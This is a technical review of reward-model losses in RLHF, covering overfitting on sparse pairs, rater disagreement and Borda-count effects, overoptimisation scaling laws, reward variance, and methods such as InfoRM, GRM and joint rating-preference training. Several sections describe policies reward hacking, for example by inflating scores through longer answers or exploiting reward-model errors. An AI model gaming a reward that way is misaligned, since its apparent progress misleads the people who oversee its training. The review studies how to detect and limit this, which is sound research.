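Reward models often get worse on held-out data after one pass through their training pairs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces this to pairs of answers that are rarely compared in the data. Suppose answer X has a true quality of 1, and Y and Z both have 0. The dataset compares X with Y 1,000 times but with Z only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Z has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the plain loss keeps pushing Z's score further above X's, because no other label contradicts the result, and a policy that maximises the reward ends up choosing Z.

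This does little harm early in training. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. X has about 460 more wins than losses and Z has one more, so X scores far higher. The model fits Z's lucky win only after further steps. Stopping after one pass therefore penalises answers with little evidence, but it also leaves well-supported score gaps too small.

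Iterative data smoothing tries to avoid that cost by changing the labels during training. Each label starts at y = 1 for a win, and after every pass the algorithm moves it towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β) · y + β · σ(Δ)

When a pair has many comparisons, the gap reaches the right size before the labels change much, but with only one comparison, the label softens before the gap has grown. In Zhu and colleagues' continuous version of the algorithm, if one comparison moves the gap at the same rate as β moves the label, a single win leads to a final gap of 0.40, ten unanimous wins to 1.63, and 100 to 3.36. If the labels on a pair conflict, however, the gap can settle only at zero, so training has to stop before the algorithm erases what the model has learned.

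Zhu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts and answers with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, with Bradley-Terry noise. Held-out loss began to rise after one or two passes with the plain loss but kept falling with smoothing. The theory explains this only in part, because it assumes that labels change slowly, and the experiments used β = 0.7. After two updates, the original label had a weight of 9%, and the model was learning mostly from its own earlier predictions. The team also found that restoring the best checkpoint after each pass helped, since bad labels at one stage could damage the model.

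The simulated labels contained random errors but no shared bias, although Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias may also cause overfitting. Averaging can't remove a shared bias, and a loss fits it as if it were a real preference. In open preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite in *Patterning in Practice*. They kept the pairwise loss and changed the weights of the training pairs. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the RM-Bench pairs where style favours the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where style favours the right one. This shift is consistent with less reliance on style, although the team had chosen the weights to produce it on the same benchmark.

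### When raters want different things

Now suppose the raters make no mistakes but disagree. For one prompt, 60% of them give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while the other 40% give A a 0 and B a 4. A reward model trained with squared error predicts the mean scores, 2.4 for A and 3.4 for B, so it favours B, the minority's choice. The pairwise loss uses only the fact that 60% prefer A, so a model trained with it favours the majority's choice, scoring A higher by 0.41.

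The other losses also differ in how they handle wrong and conflicting labels. In the table, a one-point difference means "slightly better" and a four-point difference means "much better". The margins, weights and soft labels are those from the earlier sections.

| Loss | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|
| Squared error | −1.00 |
| Squared error, ratings standardised per rater | +0.40 |
| Absolute error | +1.00 |
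| Plain pairwise | +0.41 |
| Pairwise with margins of 1 and 3 | +0.40 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 |
| Pairwise scaled by 1 and 3 | −0.69 |
| Sigmoid | Positive, without limit |

The absolute error and the sigmoid loss, which resist wrong labels, both favour the answer that the majority prefers. They give the 40% who disagree no more weight than they would give careless raters. Standardising each rater's scores is a common remedy for harsh and lenient raters. If each person rated only these two answers, it makes the minority's four-point difference the same size as the majority's one-point difference, so squared error then favours the majority's answer too.

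B isn't necessarily the right choice, because averaging ratings assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's and lets raters gain influence by exaggerating. In a comparison, each rater gets one vote, however strongly they feel.

### The Borda count

When labels depend on something the model can't see, such as who the rater was, the pairwise loss ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating the other answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this and calls the unseen factors hidden context. With three or more answers, then, the pairwise loss doesn't follow majority rule either.

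The proof follows from the gradient. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient for each answer's score is zero, which means that

Σ_c σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c P(a over c)

where c runs over the other answers. The number of wins the model predicts for answer a must equal the number it actually gets. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with more wins gets the higher score. (A small penalty on squared scores doesn't change the order.)

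Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. X is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, Y is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and Z is worth 2 to everyone. X has the highest mean, and a 60% majority prefers it to each of the others. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, which gives Y a Borda count of 0.60 against X's 0.57, and the pairwise loss ranks Y first. If the data contained only X and Y, X would win, so the ranking of two answers can depend on a third that loses to both.

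The theorem assumes unlimited data, a freely adjustable score for every answer, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Real datasets usually have only one comparison of two answers for each prompt, so the result describes a tendency of the loss more than what a particular network will learn. Under the same assumptions, the pairwise loss ranks answers by mean utility if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can differ from this when some answers divide people more than others do.

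They tested a practical case with HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A model trained on both sets of original labels could infer the criterion from the prompt, because harmful requests came mainly from one part of the data. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the pairs by the opposite criterion, then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward models with the pairwise loss.

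| Training labels | Unsafe answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer (the first column of results), the model trained on mixed labels scored the unsafe answer higher a quarter of the time, because that answer's helpfulness could outweigh its harm. The experiment shows that a model can blend two standards into one that no rater held. The relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, where the prompt showed which criterion applied.

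### Other voting rules, separate groups and reported disagreement

A developer who dislikes the Borda count can train a network to predict the vote share for any pair and choose a voting rule afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, needs only these shares. In the three-answer example, Copeland's rule would choose X. But in the case with 60% and 40%, both it and the Borda count would choose A, because comparisons don't record how much the minority loses. The team also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum later proved a similar limit for policies.

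Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. One model would then favour A and the other B, and a product could use whichever suits the user. This requires a record of each rater's group or criterion, which many datasets lack, and it leaves less data for each model. If everyone must get the same answer, the developer still has to combine the groups' scores. Pairwise scores are poorly suited to this because their scale reflects agreement within a group, so adding them would favour the more united group even if the other had more at stake.

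A reward model can also represent disagreement between labels by outputting a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models and measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. With a normal distribution for each answer, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture revealed the conflict, even though the model had no information about its source.

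The team also used the distributions to rank answers more cautiously. When they ranked by the 1% quantile of a ten-level distribution instead of its mean, the unsafe answer came first on 13.4% of the trick prompts instead of 32.1%, with the same accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking by a low quantile is itself a rule for combining interests. In the case with 60% and 40%, the 10% quantile is 0 for A and 3 for B, so the rule picks B, which protects the minority. It would also pick B if only 11% of raters had given A a 0, and it doesn't distinguish deliberate 0s from misclicks.

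## What the loss does to a policy trained on the reward

Pairwise accuracy tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write high-scoring answers, which can be unlike anything in the reward model's training or test data. A loss that raises accuracy by two points may therefore make the policy better, worse or no different. To find out which, researchers have to train a policy on each reward model and judge its answers by a more trusted standard.

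### The gold-reward test

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the usual form of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. The learned reward kept rising during optimisation, while the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

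Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The gold reward rises faster at the start when α is higher and declines earlier when β is higher. Under the first formula, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

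Larger reward models and more data both gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy.

Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the decline in gold reward. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Optimisation then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a 2-point gain in learned reward still brings a 1-point gain in gold reward. For the gold reward to fall, some answers must have errors that are unusually large or systematic. A loss that improves average accuracy can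 therefore leave the decline in place if it does not correct the few badly inflated scores.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If so, validation loss would be a good predictor of how well the policy performs. But they did not compare loss functions, and validation losses from different functions are not on the same scale.

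### How much the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length did not prevent it.

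*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean formula. It proves that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 8.7. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 12%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

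The limit holds for any way of learning from the comparisons, whatever the loss, though a better loss can bring the policy closer to it. Exact ratings of the same answers would not raise the limit, because the proof depends only on how many answers appear in the data. However, the proof makes the strong assumption that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so nothing can be learned from the data about answers outside it. A real reward model generalises from similar text.

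### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy tends to write to a prompt. Accuracy does not depend on this variance. For example, scores of 2, 1.99 and −50 can put three answers in the right order, but a policy that almost never writes the third answer would get nearly the same reward for almost every answer it wrote.

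The reason lies in the gradient that trains the policy. Ignoring the KL penalty, it is

average over y of (r(y) − r̄) · ∇log π(y)

where r̄ is the mean reward and ∇log π(y) is the change in parameters that makes answer y more likely. If all probable answers score close to the mean, every term is close to zero. The gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

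They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model from which the policy learns arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one from which it learns quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and much lower scores to everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every answer. It shows that such reward models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

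In the main experiment, ArmoRM served as the true reward and the policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences with the plain pairwise loss, each using a different mix of training data from the policy and UltraFeedback. A sixth used ArmoRM's own scores, compressed without changing their order. All the rewards were put on the same scale, so a constant multiplier cannot explain the differences in variance.

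| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are based on six reward models, and the negative one is largely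 due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly.

The advantage of high variance is also temporary. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence. Variance doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because it uses only the order of the scores.

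### How losses change the spread

Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes their variance, but a developer can undo this by adjusting the KL penalty. The size of the reward gaps between similar answers, relative to the gaps between very different ones, matters more because a policy's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

Suppose a reward model has a gap of 4 on clear pairs and 1 on close pairs. Llama 2's margins of 3 and 0 would turn these into 7 and 1 if each margin shifted its gap by the full amount. After rescaling so that clear pairs are again 4 apart, close pairs are only 0.57 apart. APLOT gives the larger margin to hard pairs, which instead widens their gap relative to clear pairs. Llama 2's margins could therefore slow a policy's learning even while raising accuracy on clear pairs. This is an inference from Razin and colleagues' theory, since they did not compare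 losses.

A penalty on squared scores mostly shrinks large gaps. With a coefficient of 0.01, it limits the gap on a unanimous pair to 3.4, but on a pair where 75% of raters agree, it lowers the loss-minimizing gap only from 1.10 to 1.04. The gaps between similar answers therefore become larger relative to the other gaps. Regression on a coarse scale risks shrinking the gaps between similar answers, because answers that share a rating get the same target.

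GRPO's standardised rewards remove differences in spread between prompts, so scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 have the same effect as 0, 5 and 10. This speeds up learning where the small differences are real, but it also amplifies noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where common reward models give almost identical scores to all images for one prompt. Training then mostly optimises tiny, spurious differences, and the scores rise while the images get worse. *MMR1* (2025) instead favours prompts with varied rewards. It proves that under a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement in training reward on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards, though a higher training reward need not mean better quality.

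Developers can also limit the spread of rewards after training the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) standardised each group's rewards and then applied tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1. If seven answers score 0 and an eighth scores 20, standardising gives −0.38 and 2.65, and tanh turns these into −0.36 and 0.99, so the outlier still ranks highest but has much less influence.

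With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, bounding the scores with tanh extended stable training from 550 to 950 steps. It raised the policy's score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, from 48.7 to 50.8, but after correcting for style, the score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was already stable, and leaving out tanh and two other stabilising techniques gave slightly better results. Bounding the scores therefore seems to help most when the reward model is weak, and some of the gain may come from style.

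### Joint training on preferences and ratings

The joint model of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026), which has separate outputs for preferences and ratings, did better in best-of-n sampling than a purely pairwise model. They explain this with a bound that links squared error to errors in predicted preferences.

Let e_A and e_B be the errors in two answers' scores. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the error in the predicted preference is at most |e_A − e_B|/4. From this they conclude that the average error is at most

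(1/4) · √(2 · MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. The constant is right if the errors are uncorrelated and average zero, but it is too small in general. Suppose the true gap is −1 and the errors are +1 and −1. The MSE is 1 and the bound is 0.354, yet the predicted gap is +1 and the probability moves from 0.269 to 0.731, an error of 0.462. Changing the formula to (1/2) · √MSE repairs it.

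Even the repaired bound guarantees little about ranking. If two answers' true scores differ by 0.2, errors of −0.15 on the better answer and +0.15 on the worse one reverse their order, with an MSE of only about 0.02. Adding 10 to every true score gives an MSE of 100 but leaves the order unchanged. The bound is also an average over the training pairs, whereas a policy exploits errors on answers outside them. A small error in the predicted ratings does not by itself imply a small error in the separate preference output.

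A further theorem, meant to close that last gap, states that joint training gives both outputs a lower squared error than separate training, in the limit of unlimited data. This is plausible when both kinds of label depend on the same features, because each then helps to estimate them. But the joint model learns from two datasets and each separate model from one, so the lower error comes from the additional labels at least as much as from the regression loss. The theorem does not address reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

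The evidence from trained policies is stronger than the theory. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored it with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. When the reward models had learned from the same source as the policy's prompts, the policy trained on the plain pairwise model rose slowly in gold reward and then fell, while the pairwise model's own score kept rising. The policy trained on the joint model rose in gold reward throughout the run. The joint model also did better when the reward models had learned from Skywork's pairs and the policy's prompts came from elsewhere.

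In that second setting, the plain model showed no clear reward hacking when it was built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The joint model still did better, so part of its advantage there comes from a more useful reward rather than from resistance to reward hacking. Performance that is still rising when a run ends could also peak and then fall if training continued.

Joint training improved the rating outputs even more than the preference output. With Mistral as the base and 40,000 preference pairs, it raised the rating outputs' average from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. This may be the most useful result for a developer with few ratings and many preferences.

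### Extra terms in the pairwise loss

Other methods keep the pairwise loss and add terms to it. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced GRM, which keeps the language-modelling head and trains it to generate text while the model learns the reward, to keep reward training from distorting the general-purpose features in the hidden states. The table compares GRM with other changes to the loss, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on one source of preference pairs and tested on RewardBench.

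| Loss | 400,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| With margin | 70.2 | 66.1 |
| With label smoothing | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| GRM, best variant | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Joint with ratings | 72.8 | 71.0 |

GRM's lead over the plain loss is larger with less data, which fits its purpose. But GRM did not prevent overoptimisation. In Zhang and colleagues' matched-source PPO test, the gold reward rose quickly and then fell. With Skywork's pairs and the Gemma base, GRM improved the policy under PPO, but the answers it selected in best-of-n sampling got worse as the number of candidates grew. Zhang and colleagues also say that generating text and scoring answers pull the hidden states in different directions, which makes training unstable and sensitive to the weight of the extra term.

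InfoRM, from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compresses each answer into a latent vector z before scoring it. Training maximises

I(z; preference) − β · I(z; text)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the strength of the compression. The vector should keep what predicts the preference and lose everything else. This works against features that are irrelevant to the labels. It is less clear that it works against length, because longer answers do win more often in many datasets, and length therefore helps to predict the label.

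Developers can also use the latent vectors to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues found, across four language models and 15 datasets, that the latent vectors of hacked answers lie far from those of answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the original answers vary in each direction. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large has a probability below 1% under a normal distribution. Developers can use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training, and can replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the distance.

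In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained on InfoRM did consistently better than those trained on a standard reward model, and the distance penalty improved them further. GPT-4 also labeled which answers were hacked, so the results so far show that the detector agrees with GPT-4. An unusually good answer could also be an outlier, although Miao and colleagues report that normal answers stayed close to the original ones.

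### Scores for unfinished answers

The usual pairwise loss trains only the score at an answer's last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms that train the scores at every earlier token as well:

L = L_pair + 0.01 · Σₖ (rₖ − r_K)² + 0.1 · Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)²

Here rₖ is the score after token k, r_K is the final score, and both sums run over the two answers in the pair. The first sum pulls each partial score towards the final one, and the second pulls it towards the next score. Gradients flow only through the earlier score in each bracket, so the final score is not pulled towards the partial ones. The mean minimises expected squared error, so each partial score should approach the expected final score given the text so far.

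For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy based on the first half of each answer rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on full answers barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. In an example about the Fibonacci sequence, the score dropped sharply at the first wrong number. The weights on the extra terms have to be small, because when Nikulkov used only the first extra term and raised its weight to 1, accuracy on full answers fell to 72.8%.

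The new reward model did not produce a better policy. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the policy trained with it won 33.7% and the policy trained with the plain reward model won 34.3% (p = 0.85). The new model did reduce memory use and training time. PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer, but the new reward model can also make this prediction. Using it unchanged as both the reward model and the value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. For the judged comparison, however, Nikulkov gave the value model some extra training, so the full savings and the equal quality come from different versions.

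It is also possible to resist exploitation without changing the reward model's loss at all. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before an answer switched from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse:

(distance of the score from the group mean) / (distance of the hidden state from the group mean)

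Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above the mean, with hidden states 2 and 10 units from the average one. To erase that advantage, the weights would have to move by 0.25 for the first answer but only 0.05 for the second, so the second answer's reward is less trustworthy and has less influence on the policy. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, this method had the highest win rate under a gold reward in most settings. It beat an approach that combines several reward models. Changes to policy training may therefore provide some of the gains researchers hope to get from a better loss, with fewer resources.

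### When benchmark scores mislead

Razin and colleagues' table shows that a reward model can do well on a benchmark and poorly on the policy's own answers. Of the five learned models, the one trained with no data from the policy was the most accurate on UltraFeedback, at 76.2%, and the least accurate on the policy's answers, at 58.7%. The team found that reward models of this type worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. All five models used the same loss, so the source of the answers alone produced these differences.

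The best reward model also depended on the policy when Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

Wang, Lee and colleagues used the plain pairwise loss to train reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 respectively on RewardBench. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The policy trained with the largest had the best ArenaHard results after correction for style, and scored about 3 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems than the policy trained with the smallest. With the smallest reward model, the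 policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers.

They report that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily bring a better ArenaHard score, and suggest that gains above about 90 no longer matter much. Their own results only partly fit this hypothesis, since the reward model with the highest score also trained the best policy. The reward models they compared also differed in size, which affects much besides accuracy. Still, many of the differences between losses in the head-to-head tests are smaller than 2 points and lie above 90, where this experiment gives little reason to expect that a higher score will bring a better policy.

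### Tests that change only the loss

Very few experiments train reward models that differ only in their loss and then train a policy on each. The comparisons by Böhm, Kreutzer, Sun, Zhang and their colleagues each meet only one of these conditions. Katkuri and colleagues met both, but they trained robot policies, and their results were too noisy to show a difference between the losses.

Nikulkov's experiment is among the closest tests of this in language models, although the value model changed along with the loss. Its result is also imprecise. A gap of 0.6 points with a p-value of 0.85 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could be 5 points in either direction. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take about 6,000 comparisons, assuming the same share of ties and order-dependent verdicts. It would also take several training runs per loss, because two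 policies trained on the same reward model can differ by chance.
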